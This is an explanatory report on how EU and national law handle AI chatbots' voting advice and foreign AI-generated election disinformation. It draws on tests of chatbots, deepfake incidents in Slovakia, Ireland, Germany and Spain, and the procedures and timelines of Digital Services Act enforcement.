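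According to Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections*, ChatGPT and Copilot repeated none of Fidesz's inaccurate claims. Gemini reinforced the error in half of its answers, and Grok repeated false or misleading elements in five out of eight. With Tisza's messages, Copilot made errors in five answers and the other chatbots in one each. The results show no consistent tilt towards one side. ChatGPT made the fewest errors overall, although in the March test by Liberties it almost never matched the Tisza profile to Tisza. Recognising a false claim and matching a set of opinions to a party are separate abilities, so a chatbot may be good at one and bad at the other.

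The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), ran a larger test before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It created 200 typical voter profiles for each party in the Dutch parliament and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat for advice. It then compared the answers with the results of two established Dutch voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, Euronews, 2025).

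According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Fifteen parties sat in that parliament, so chatbots that matched every profile correctly would have named these two in about 13% of cases. The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB, even to voters whose views matched those parties exactly.

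Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, thinks the models pick whichever party seems the safe choice on a voter's side of the spectrum. This would also fit the Hungarian results, since Fidesz was the obvious choice for one set of views. Old data cannot fully explain the pattern, because the chatbots recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

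The AP had no power over the quality of voting advice, so it published its findings a week before the vote and warned voters not to rely on chatbots. The AI Act's high-risk rules may do little to change this. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside them, and if they do cover it, the AI Office, not the AP, would probably supervise a company such as OpenAI or Google.

### The companies' replies and the limits of scripted prompts

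Companies have also disputed such tests in the United States. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots voters' practical questions on behalf of a nonprofit. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the findings reported by the broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. In NPR's own test, four out of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pressed.

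OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Microsoft and Meta replied in general terms, and SpaceX, which now owns Grok, did not respond. In the test, Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three. Anthropic told NPR that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the public website.

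Anthropic's objection is fair in principle, because a model that a researcher reaches through a developer interface may lack the instructions, web search and filters of the product that voters use. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a Danish test with a related limit. In February and March 2026, the researchers tested models from several companies without giving them background information, and found that the models tended to favour certain parties. This is a good way to measure what a model has absorbed in training, but a voter's chatbot may search the web before answering.

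The objection has less force against Liberties, which used the public websites. Liberties acknowledges that its study has other limits, since it tested only two systems, with a few profiles and fixed wording, and did not use mobile phones. Real voters seldom hold every position of one party. They also ask follow-up questions, and one who had heard of Tisza could have asked why it was missing. But a profile copied from a party's own positions should be the easiest to match. If a chatbot fails to match it, there is little reason to trust that chatbot with a voter who agrees with one party on taxes and another on Ukraine.

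Timing is harder to deal with. Companies update their chatbots often, so a result from March may not hold in April, and running a new test and coding the results takes time. Still, companies sometimes act on outside tests. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a report on the 2024 German state elections, says that the group's research led to much more reliable safeguards against election misinformation in the German version of Copilot. But barriers to data access greatly restricted the group's work on other chatbots.

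### What designation as a search engine changes

The DSA could remove some of those barriers. Liberties thinks the Commission should treat ChatGPT and Gemini as very large search engines, because people use them like search engines. In April, Liberties acknowledged that the law was open to interpretation. In July, it was still calling for general-purpose AI systems to have that status, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026).

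Google Search has been designated a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) since 2023, so the AI summaries in its results already fall under the DSA's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Answers to the same questions in the separate Gemini app may not. For ChatGPT, much depends on which users count towards the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company could argue that only people who use its chatbot's web search should count, and that designation should cover only that function. The duties would then apply only when the chatbot searched the web before recommending a party.

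Once the Commission designates a service, the company has four months to comply with the risk and audit duties. The election guidelines, which include recommendations on AI answers about elections, then apply to the chatbot, and the Commission can investigate and fine the company. Approved researchers can also request internal data, so they do not have to rely only on prompting the chatbot themselves.

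None of this forbids voting advice or sets a standard for its accuracy. A company might decide that adding a disclaimer had reduced the risk enough, and the Commission would have to show that the disclaimer was ineffective. The Liberties findings would help, because the disclaimers in Hungary came before detailed advice and may have made that advice more credible. National authorities would still have no power to order a correction if a chatbot left a major party out of its answers a week before a vote.

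### How voting advice applications work

The older voting advice tools StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask about 30 questions and compare the user's answers with the parties' positions. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education runs, began as an adaptation of StemWijzer and works in much the same way. Anyone can see the questions and follow how these tools reach their results, though the choice and weighting of the questions can still favour one party.

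No EU law deals specifically with these applications. Because they apply fixed rules that people wrote, they probably fall outside the AI Act. Researchers in the field have drawn up a voluntary code, the Lausanne Declaration, under which makers should be impartial and open about their method. Public bodies face stricter national law. In May 2019, days before the European elections, an administrative court in Cologne barred the German agency from offering the Wahl-O-Mat in its existing form. Users could compare their answers with only eight parties at a time, and the court agreed with Volt, a small party, that this put lesser-known parties at a disadvantage and breached their right to equal opportunities. The two sides settled within days, and the tool was online again before the vote.

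Volt could challenge a public agency in its own country over a fixed method that the court could inspect. In Hungary in 2026, Tisza would have had to challenge a private company based abroad over answers that changed from one run to the next. The constitutional duty to treat parties equally also binds mainly the state, and what it requires of a private company is much less clear.

Some newer tools combine the two approaches. Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched Wahl.Chat before Germany's federal election of February 2025. It uses party manifestos to answer questions, attributes each position to the party and tells the user when it finds none. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a Dutch chatbot that explains difficult terms with answers written by researchers. Tools like Wahl.Chat may have more difficulty than ChatGPT with the AI Act's test of intention, because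 they exist for elections. Wahl.Chat's makers would at least have to argue that they intend to inform voters and not to influence them.

### Whether chatbots should refuse

Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice, as they already do with some questions about improvised weapons. Liberties would allow personalised advice only if it met high standards of accuracy, transparency and consistency, and otherwise wants chatbots to direct voters to official election sites or trusted voting tools. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, opposes chatbots making recommendations. He thinks voters should ask them about the parties instead, since a chatbot can explain a term that a questionnaire leaves undefined. In his research, participants without a university degree were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards.

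That line is sensible but hard to enforce. Most of the answers in the Hungarian test contained no explicit recommendation, but many still favoured some parties over others. An honest comparison of party programmes will also show a voter which one is closest to her views.

Brazil's rules go further than any of the EU laws. Its electoral court has forbidden chatbots to recommend, rank or give opinions on candidates and parties, even when a user asks. Weeks after the court set the rules, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the best candidates in the 2026 elections, and all three ranked them, according to a report carried by the Black Belt News Network. The court had clear rules and power over the subject, but it did not get immediate compliance. It is also unsettled whether the AI Act would allow an EU member state to copy the ban.

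## AI content made abroad and national orders to remove it

The companies behind chatbots can be identified and located, but whoever makes a fake campaign video may be untraceable and may live outside the EU. The platform that carries the video answers to authorities in Dublin and Brussels, while the voters who watch it live in another country. The voters' country still has one direct tool. If its law allows, a court or agency can order a platform in another member state to take down a particular post without first asking Dublin or Brussels.

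### One video on the day before a French vote

Suppose France is holding a presidential election on a Sunday. At 10 a.m. on Saturday, ten hours after campaign silence began, an account run from outside the EU posts a video styled as a television bulletin, in which an AI-generated version of a candidate announces that she is withdrawing. The platform has its EU seat in Ireland. The last polling stations close at 8 p.m. on Sunday, 34 hours after the video appeared.

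Several laws apply to the maker, at least on paper. French criminal law treats an online offence as committed in France if the victim lives there and the offence carries a prison sentence, so a Paris prosecutor can open a case over a deepfake published without consent. The Electoral Code also punishes anyone who diverts votes or makes people abstain by spreading false news. The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes covers professional users outside the EU if people in the EU use what they produce. But the prosecutor has to identify the maker and then get help from the state where that person lives. That takes months, and the state won't help if it paid for the video.

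The platform is easier to reach. Under the DSA it isn't liable for illegal posts it does not know about, but once it knows of one it must act quickly or lose that protection. Anyone can notify it, including the candidate. Most large platforms also forbid impersonation in their terms, and reporting a fake under those terms is usually the fastest way to get it taken down, because the company does not have to decide what French law requires. The European Commission could ask the company how it had prepared for the election, but it does not rule on individual posts.

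French electoral law applies to the campaign wherever the video came from. From midnight it forbids electronic distribution of campaign messages, so the uploader has probably broken it, and so has anyone in France who shares the clip to support another candidate. Few French bodies can do much about the clip itself. Viginum, the government unit that tracks foreign digital interference, can detect and publicly describe the operation. Arcom, the media regulator and French Digital Services Coordinator, can call the company and alert the Commission. The police can order removals without a judge mainly for terrorist content and child sexual abuse material. To have an election lie removed, the candidate or the prosecutor has to go to court.

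### What a removal order must contain

According to its preamble (Council of the EU, 2022), the DSA provides no legal basis for orders to remove content and does not regulate their territorial scope or cross-border enforcement. If a state's own law does not let anyone order the removal of an election lie, Article 9 therefore does not supply that power. Romania's electoral bureau could issue its removal orders in 2024 only because national rules allowed it to.

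Article 9 harmonises the form of the order and the platform's duty to respond to it. The content must be illegal, and the definition in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* covers any information that breaks EU law or the law of any member state, whatever the subject, as long as the national law itself complies with EU law. The French order would have to include:

- the legal basis on which the court or authority acts;
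- the reasons why the video is illegal, with the specific provision it breaks;
- the identity of the issuing authority;
- enough information to find the video, such as its exact web address;
- the ways in which the platform and the uploader can challenge the order.

The authority may write the order in French, but if the company has declared English as its working language, the authority must attach an English translation of at least these elements. It sends the order and any translation to an electronic contact point that each company must maintain.

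The platform must then report without undue delay whether and when it acted on the order, and tell the uploader. *Decisions to act against illegal content*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that the authority forwards the order and the reply to its own country's coordinator. That coordinator sends a copy to all the others. The Irish regulator will therefore hear about the French order, but its consent is not needed.

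An order must not cover more territory than is strictly necessary. In a cross-border case, the Council of the EU text limits the effect in principle to the state that issued the order, unless the illegality comes directly from EU law, as with broadcasts by the Russian state outlet RT, which the EU banned in 2022, or the authority considers that the rights at stake need wider protection. For the fake withdrawal, the platform would probably block the video for users in France and leave it up elsewhere. A French citizen in Brussels who votes at the consulate could still watch it on Sunday morning and send it to her family in Lille.

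Copies are a bigger problem because an order under Article 9 covers specific items, and the same clip may be uploaded many times. The Court of Justice made this somewhat easier in 2019, in a case that the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek brought against Facebook. It ruled that national courts may order a host to remove posts identical to one they have found illegal, whoever uploaded them. The order may also cover posts with essentially the same content, provided the host does not have to make its own legal assessment, and EU law does not prevent it from applying worldwide. Platforms can find identical files automatically, but versions with a new voice, a cropped frame or different captions are harder to find, and EU law forbids authorities to make platforms monitor everything their users post.

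### Finding out who posted it

Under Article 10, a French authority can order the platform to provide information about the account behind the video, if French or EU law gives it that power. The order must identify the account and explain why the information is necessary and proportionate, unless the explanation would endanger a criminal investigation. The platform has to hand over only data it already collected to run its service.

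For a video from abroad, this may amount to a disposable email address and the internet address of a rented server. If the account paid to promote the video, the payment details will be more useful. Under the Council of the EU text, the rules also cover only information about identified users, not aggregate figures. A French authority therefore can't use Article 10 to find out how many people in Lyon saw the video, although that number would matter a great deal in a dispute over the election result.

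Since August 2026, prosecutors have had a second route under a 2023 EU regulation on electronic evidence, which lets them send an order directly to a company's representative in another member state. The representative must normally answer within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The regulation limits emergencies to threats to life, physical safety or critical infrastructure, so a false announcement that a candidate has withdrawn probably does not qualify.

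### When a platform refuses

A platform that ignores the French order breaks two rules, which different authorities enforce. Article 9 of the DSA requires it to report what it has done about the order, and if it doesn't, its supervisor in Ireland or the Commission can pursue it. The duty to take the video down comes from French law. According to the preamble, the state that issued the order should be able to enforce it under its own law.

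French courts can attach a penalty for every day of delay. A company with an office, staff and advertising income in Paris has good reason to take that seriously, but one with no presence in France might not, and the penalty would then have to be collected in Ireland. EU rules make most civil judgments enforceable in other member states without a new trial, so a candidate who had sued over the use of her face could rely on them. No comparable general system exists for the fines and orders of electoral commissions and other administrative bodies. In either case, collection would begin long after the vote.

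Once a platform receives an order to remove an illegal video, it can no longer claim ignorance, and it may have to compensate the candidate if it ignores the order. The company must also consider its users' freedom of expression, and it can challenge an order it thinks unlawful, though delay helps whoever wants the video to stay up.

### The French judge's 48 hours

France has had a procedure for election falsehoods since December 2018, after a presidential campaign in which hackers leaked thousands of emails from Emmanuel Macron's team hours before the pre-election silence began. The procedure applies from three months before the month of a national or European vote. A prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with an interest can ask a judge in Paris to order hosts and internet providers to stop the spread of false claims. The judge must rule within 48 hours, and an appeal court must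 rule within another 48 hours.

The French law covers only inaccurate or misleading claims that are likely to affect the fairness of the vote. The claims must also be spread deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means such as paid promotion or bots. When France's Constitutional Council reviewed the law, it excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations, and required both the falsehood and the danger to the vote to be manifest.

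The first case showed how hard this test is to meet. In May 2019, two Communist politicians, Marie-Pierre Vieu and Pierre Ouzoulias, asked the court to make Twitter remove a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, claiming that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. The court refused. It found the tweet exaggerated but connected to real events, since protesters had entered the hospital grounds. It also saw no evidence of artificial or automated spread. Courts have issued very few rulings under the procedure since.

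A fake video of a candidate withdrawing easily meets the test of falsehood, because she can appear in public and deny it. It is harder to prove that bots spread the video. In the first hours, most people who share it may be real voters who believe it, and the platform holds any evidence of bots. If the candidate files her request at noon on Saturday, a judge who used the full 48 hours would rule at noon on Monday, after the result of the presidential election was known. Judges can rule sooner, and she can also bring an urgent claim over the use of her image. But the 48-hour limit works much better for a lie that appears two weeks before a vote than for one that appears the day before.

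### Lawful in one state and unlawful in the next

The French judge's ruling does not make the video illegal in Germany, where the criminal code defines the deception of voters narrowly. The German offence covers tricks that make people misunderstand the ballot they are casting or that keep them from voting when they want to. It would probably not apply here, because someone who believes that her candidate has withdrawn and votes for another one still understands her ballot. The candidate could still sue in Germany over the misuse of her image and voice. The French offence fits the case much better because it also covers votes diverted by false news.

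The difference is larger for content that deceives nobody about a candidate. Germany has no campaign silence, so an unpaid, clearly labelled clip in which AI-generated pensioners recommend a party is lawful there on the Saturday before a vote. In France, the same clip breaks the silence rule from midnight on Friday. To decide whether the clip is lawful, a moderator in Dublin needs to know which election it concerns, which country the viewer is in and what time it is there.

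Platforms can block a video country by country, which respects the differences between national laws but lets it circulate across the border. Removing it everywhere is simpler, but lets the strictest state influence what voters in the other 26 can see. Article 9 limits the territorial scope of orders partly to prevent this, but the limit binds only the authorities, so a company may still delete the video worldwide under its own terms.

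### General rules for platforms based elsewhere

The Court of Justice's judgment of 9 November 2023 in case C-376/22 largely prevents a government from replacing these separate orders with one law that requires every platform to stop election lies within an hour.

The case concerned a 2021 Austrian law that required domestic and foreign communication platforms to set up systems for reporting and checking potentially illegal content. The Austrian media authority KommAustria declared that the law covered services of Google, Meta and TikTok, although all three companies have their EU seat in Ireland (Lacourt 2023, *CJEU judgment*). The companies challenged the decisions, and Austria's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the e-Commerce Directive.

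The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 follows the country-of-origin principle. The member state where an online service is established regulates it, and other member states may not add their own restrictions. They may make exceptions to protect interests such as public policy, public security or consumers, but only through measures against "a given" service. They must normally first ask the home state to act and notify the Commission, unless the matter is urgent. The Court of Justice of the EU has ruled that a member state may not subject a platform established in another member state to "general and abstract obligations", according to its press release *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023). A law covering a whole category of services is not a measure against a given service, whatever its purpose.

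A French rule that required all platforms to slow down political posts during campaign silence would fail against a company in Dublin for the same reason, and so might general duties like those the 2018 law placed on platforms. According to the Council of the EU text, however, the directive's conditions do not apply to orders on specific items, such as an order to remove a particular video, because these orders do not in principle restrict a company's freedom to provide services. This explanation is in the preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them as an article would.

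Chavannes and van den Heuvel (2024) describe a second obstacle in *The pre-emptive effect of the Digital Services Act*. The DSA aims at full harmonisation, which leaves little room for national law on subjects it already covers. The two Amsterdam lawyers, who advise digital companies, accept that the country-of-origin principle causes tension because it makes states trust another state's enforcement on sensitive domestic political questions. Doubts about Irish enforcement were one reason the member states insisted on putting the Commission in charge of the very large platforms. When Spain announced a social media ban for under-16s, a Commission spokesperson called extra national obligations on platforms "a clear no-go" (Jones, *Brussels cautions EU countries against overstepping with social media crackdowns*).

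There are good reasons for the Court's approach. Without it, a platform might face 27 sets of duties, and a government could write rules against its critics in the name of election integrity. But the approach also means that the state holding the election can act only on items it has already found, one at a time or in batches of copies, while regulators in Dublin and Brussels oversee the design of the service.

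### Faked recordings in Slovakia and Ireland

The best-known European case happened before most of these rules applied. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on Facebook and Telegram in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, appeared to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had produced it.

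Slovakia's 48-hour campaign silence had just begun, and it hampered the people who wanted to rebut the recording more than those who spread it. Morgan Meaker (2023) reported in *Slovakia's Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* that the media and politicians were supposed to stay quiet during this period. Meta's rules on manipulated media at the time covered faked video but not faked audio. Nobody has publicly established who made the recording, and there appears to be no reliable count of how many people heard it or how long each copy stayed online.

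Šimečka's party came second with 18%, behind Robert Fico's Smer with 23%. There is little evidence for many commentators' conclusion that a deepfake decided the election. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that the focus on one recording hides what made voters receptive to it, including widespread distrust of institutions and politicians who had long spread pro-Russian stories themselves. No study has measured how many people changed their vote because of the audio. It may have affected the result, but Smer's win after its release isn't enough to show that it did.

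A case in Ireland two years later closely resembles the French example. A few days before the presidential election of 24 October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. It imitated the public broadcaster RTÉ and used AI versions of its presenters. Irish press reports put its reach in the tens of thousands within hours. Meta took down the video and the account behind it, but copies turned up on other platforms. Connolly called it a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters and won the election with 63% of the vote. Public reporting has not identified the maker, so it may not have been a foreign operation.

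Ireland should have been the easiest place in the EU to deal with this, because Meta has its European seat there and the state holding the election was also the state of establishment. The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, contacted Meta about the video, and the company removed it under its own rules without a formal order. A 2022 Irish act included powers against online election disinformation, such as takedown notices. But the government had not brought that part into force by the general election of November 2024, partly because of doubts in Brussels about its compatibility with EU law.

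### Foreign operations in the German campaign of 2025

Germany saw more of this content, and its origin was clearer. In January 2025, the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV and the news-rating company NewsGuard exposed a network of more than a hundred German-language websites. Many looked like ordinary news outlets and contained largely AI-written text, so that invented scandals about politicians would later seem to come from an established source. The investigators linked the network to a Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516.

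In the last week of the campaign, videos appeared to show postal ballots in Leipzig that left out the AfD and election workers in Hamburg shredding AfD votes. The local authorities said the ballots were fake. Two days before the vote, the German security services attributed the videos to the same operation. The videos seem to have been staged with printed paper, so a rule about AI content would not have covered the most damaging claim of the campaign. In December 2025 the German government formally blamed Russia and summoned its ambassador.

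Data on how many people saw this material are incomplete. CeMAS, a Berlin centre that monitors disinformation, counted hundreds of German-language posts on X from another Russian network, Doppelgänger, over about a month before the vote, with views in the low millions. View counts on X include repeat viewers and probably some automated accounts, and the network used bots to boost its posts. The AfD won 20.8% of the vote, almost exactly what the final polls had predicted. Widespread late persuasion would probably have produced a gap between the polls and the result, but this comparison cannot rule out that months of such material had already moved opinion.

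### What monitors counted in Spain

More detailed figures are available for Spain's parliamentary election of 29 November 2026, mainly from the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called the vote on 5 October, and the operations started almost immediately.

Maldita.es' *La operación rusa ‘Matrioska’ lanza una campaña para interferir en las elecciones* (2026) ("The Russian operation 'Matrioska' launches a campaign to interfere in the elections") described videos on X that copied the look of El País, El Mundo, the news agency AFP and The Economist. Antibot4Navalny, a volunteer group that tracks pro-Russian bots, had found them. The videos claimed that Spain's economy was doomed and that elections would not help, but that leaving the EU and lifting sanctions on Russia might. According to The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign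 ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), one fake AFP report claimed, without citing a source, that 71% of Europeans did not believe elections could improve their situation. Other clips falsely showed two well-known Spanish economists, Jordi Galí and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, calling for Catalan independence and for leaving the EU.

A second set of material claimed that the government was preparing a *pucherazo*, Spanish for a rigged vote. Maldita.es' *Más de 100 contenidos llevan la palabra "fraude" o "pucherazo"* (2026) ("More than 100 items carry the word 'fraud' or 'rigging'") counted such headlines on the Spanish-language pages of Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. The third operation seems to have had no political aim. Maldita.es' *La red de desinformación política rentable* (2026) ("The profitable network of political disinformation") traced new Facebook pages to content farms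 in Vietnam that earn advertising money by sending readers to their own websites.

| Operation | Apparent origin | What the monitors measured | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrioska videos on X | Russia | Content and coordination; no audience figures | X removed some posts and suspended some accounts |
| Pravda websites | Pro-Russian network | 102 headlines on fraud, 42% of them from 16 to 27 November; no audience figures | No platform to order, since the network publishes on its own sites |
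| New Facebook pages | Content farms linked to Vietnam | 205 pages and over 3,500 short videos; one video above 59,000 plays | Meta acted against one page |

Most of these figures measure how much the operators produced, but one headline that a television host reads aloud matters more than a hundred that nobody opens. The 59,000 plays are a high number for pages with few followers but a small one in a country with tens of millions of voters, and some viewers may not have been Spanish.

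The foreign material is also hard to separate from the domestic. Pravda mostly republishes Telegram channels, and two of them, Viejos Tercios and Rafapal, supplied 45% of its fraud items, so much of this "Russian" content probably started as Spanish rumour. On X, Maldita.es' *¿Y el "pucherazo"?* (2026) found at least 1,612 posts about the alleged fraud between the calling of the election and the day before the vote, over half of them in the last two weeks. The Spanish campaign group Hazte Oír had one of the most active accounts, with at least 78 such posts. Its most viewed post, which claimed that Sánchez could steal the election through the postal vote, had about 88,000 views and led to a petition. The petition had over 53,000 signatures by the day after the vote, which is better evidence of influence than a view count, though the signatories may already have believed the claim.

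Removal orders would have been of little use against most of this material. To have the Vietnamese pages removed from Facebook, a Spanish authority would have had to list the videos and explain which legal provision each one broke. Of these pages, 97 appeared on a single day, and many published the same text and images, often AI-edited, within minutes or seconds of each other. Such coordination breaks Meta's rules but is not in itself illegal content. When Maldita.es reported all 205 pages as fake, Meta acted on fewer than one in two hundred. This may be a failure to reduce a systemic risk, which only the Commission can pursue.

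The Matrioska videos are a better target for removal orders because they copy real brands. A claim that Catalonia should secede is a lawful opinion, but using El País's logo to spread it probably infringes a trade mark. Many newspapers register their trade marks for the whole EU, in which case the infringement is illegal under EU law and an order could cover all 27 states. A newspaper may therefore have a stronger claim than the electoral authority. The two economists could also sue over the words attributed to them.

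### Spain's demand that TikTok suspend its service

During the same campaign, a Spanish minister tried to have TikTok suspended for reasons unrelated to the election. On 9 November, Maldita.es published an investigation that documented 1,183 posts with child sexual abuse material on the platform. The next day the government demanded that the company suspend operations in Spain until the material was gone. Reuters' *Spain demands that TikTok suspend operations* (2026) noted that the youth ministry could not ban the platform by itself, so the minister, Sira Rego, appealed to prosecutors and the data protection agency. Anadolu's *İspanya hükümeti, TikTok platformuna yasak getirilmesini istedi* (2026) ("The Spanish government asked for a ban on TikTok") quotes her as saying that if it were up to the government, it would have suspended the service the day before.

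Within a day, the agency refused the government's demand to block TikTok. According to Reuters' *Spanish watchdog opens TikTok probe but denies government demand to block app* (2026), it chose to act against specific links and content, and said its powers were limited because its Irish counterpart was TikTok's lead privacy regulator in Europe. Prosecutors took the matter to court. By 18 November the agency had closed its preliminary inquiry to avoid interfering with the criminal case, and had sent its information to the Irish regulator, the European Data Protection Board and the Commission, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026).

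The DSA allows a service to be blocked, but the process goes through the member state where the company is established. Peers (2026), an EU law professor, calls the threshold very high, because the company must essentially have refused to remove illegal content, with a court involved as a safeguard. To block TikTok, the Irish regulator would have to apply to an Irish court, possibly at the Commission's request. According to *Digital Services Enforcement* on legalblog.ie, the Irish High Court can then order internet providers to block access if the other DSA powers have failed, the infringement is still causing serious harm, and it amounts to a criminal offence that threatens people's life or safety. The block lasts four weeks at first. Child abuse material could meet these conditions if a company refused to remove it, but a fake video of a candidate almost certainly could not.

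National criminal courts may have more room to act. In March 2024 a Spanish judge ordered internet providers to block the messaging service Telegram in a copyright case, then withdrew the order within days because it would have been disproportionate for millions of users. The difficulty of blocking a platform also protects voters during elections. The Spanish demand came nineteen days before the vote, from a government standing for re-election, and concerned a platform its opponents used to campaign.

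## Enforcement during a campaign of a few weeks

National authorities can issue orders against individual posts. The Commission has wider powers over very large platforms, but its cases last far longer than a campaign. Before a vote, regulators therefore rely mostly on quicker tools, several of which do not bind companies.

### Campaigns and cases in days

Hungary's president announced on 13 January 2026 that the country would vote on 12 April, 89 days later. The official campaign took up the last 50 days. Germany's election of 23 February 2025 came early because the governing coalition collapsed. The parties agreed on the date in November, but the president dissolved parliament 58 days before the vote. Spain's prime minister gave 55 days' notice of the election of 29 November 2026.

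A DSA case usually starts with a request for information, and the Commission may send several. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings. Later it sends the company preliminary findings, which set out what it thinks the company has done wrong. The company may then read the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. The Commission can issue a decision and a fine only after that.

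| Case | Opened | Stage reached | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, rewards for watching videos | 22 April 2024 | Closed with binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 |
| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 February 2026 | 718 |
| X, transparency | 18 December 2023 | Fine, 5 December 2025 | 718 |
| AliExpress, illegal products | 14 March 2024 | Fine of €550 million, 20 July 2026 | 858 |
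| Meta, scam advertisements | 30 April 2024 | Preliminary findings, 3 December 2026 | 947 |

If the Commission had opened a case against a platform on the day Hungary's president set the election date and moved at the pace of the TikTok design case, it would have issued preliminary findings on 1 January 2028. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) called the findings in that case "long-awaited". At the pace of the AliExpress case, the Commission would have imposed a fine in May 2028. Even the quickest case in the table would have ended on 28 April 2026, sixteen days after the vote. That case was quick because TikTok gave in and, as Cullen International (2024) noted, promised to withdraw the feature from the EU permanently, which it could hardly do with its main feed.

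The request stage adds more time. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* shows that AliExpress received its first request for information four months before its case opened. A fine does not end the process either. The Commission had already fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million when Chávarri (2026) reported the AliExpress decision in July, in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress* ("The European Commission fines AliExpress 550 million"). It did not approve Temu's plan to put things right until late October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

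DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), written before the Commission had imposed any sanctions under the DSA, attributes the slow pace of enforcement partly to the law's complexity and partly to geopolitics. The companies also have a right to defend themselves, and a rushed decision would leave the Commission worse off if a court later annulled it.

A slow case can still help at later elections. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta weeks before the European elections of June 2024, and they cover disinformation campaigns and networks of fake accounts as well as scams. The preliminary findings of December 2026 concern only scams. But according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta failed to set up measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk,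 and the Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers. Such changes would probably also hinder the anonymous pages that bought political advertising in Hungary.

### What the quicker tools can compel

| Tool | Who uses it | What it can compel | Known use in an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Commission | Answers and documents | X, Germany 2025 |
| Order to preserve data | Commission | Storage of documents and data | TikTok and X, Germany 2025 |
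| Interim measures (Article 70) | Commission | Temporary changes to a service | None found |
| Crisis mechanism (Article 36) | Commission, if the Board recommends it | A risk assessment, countermeasures and reports | None found |
| Stress test | National coordinator, with the Commission | Nothing | Germany 2025 |
| Round table | National coordinator | Nothing | Germany 2025, Hungary and Spain 2026 |
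| Rapid response system | Signatories of a code of conduct | Nothing | European elections and Romania 2024, Hungary 2026 |

Before it has decided anything, the European Commission can prompt a change by requesting information, and it has observed that companies sometimes correct a problem as soon as they receive a request. An order to preserve data only secures evidence, but one order can cover several elections. In *The DSA Alone Won't Save Democracy* (2025), a review for Democracy Reporting International, Alvarado Rincón describes an order to TikTok that followed Romania's annulled presidential election. The order covered data on risks to any election in the EU from 24 November 2024 to 31 March 2025, so it also protected evidence about the German campaign.

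Article 70 of the DSA, the strongest of these tools, allows the Commission to order interim measures, which bind a company while the case against it continues. The Commission can do this only if it has already opened proceedings, the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the law, and the matter is urgent because the service's users risk serious damage. An order lasts for a fixed period. The Commission can renew it and can fine a company that disobeys.

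In principle, interim measures under the Digital Services Act suit an election campaign. In January 2025, before Germany's federal election, the Commission already had a case open against X. If it had found that X was secretly promoting one party, it could have tried to order the company to restore its earlier settings until the vote. But it requested X's internal documents only five weeks before the vote, and it would have had to analyse them first. It would also have had to argue that a distorted campaign does "serious damage" to the people who use X, an argument that seems untested in court.

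The threat of an order may be enough. When the Commission opened the case on TikTok's rewards programme, it said it intended to suspend the programme and gave the company two days to respond. TikTok suspended it within that time.

The crisis mechanism in Article 36 is weaker than it sounds. A crisis exists when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. If the Board recommends action, the Commission can require very large services to assess whether they contribute to the threat, limit that contribution and report back. Each company chooses its own measures, which may last up to three months and be extended once. Lawmakers had wars, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics in mind. A foreign attack on an election might qualify, especially if it included cyberattacks on the vote count, but one fake video in one member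 state almost certainly would not.

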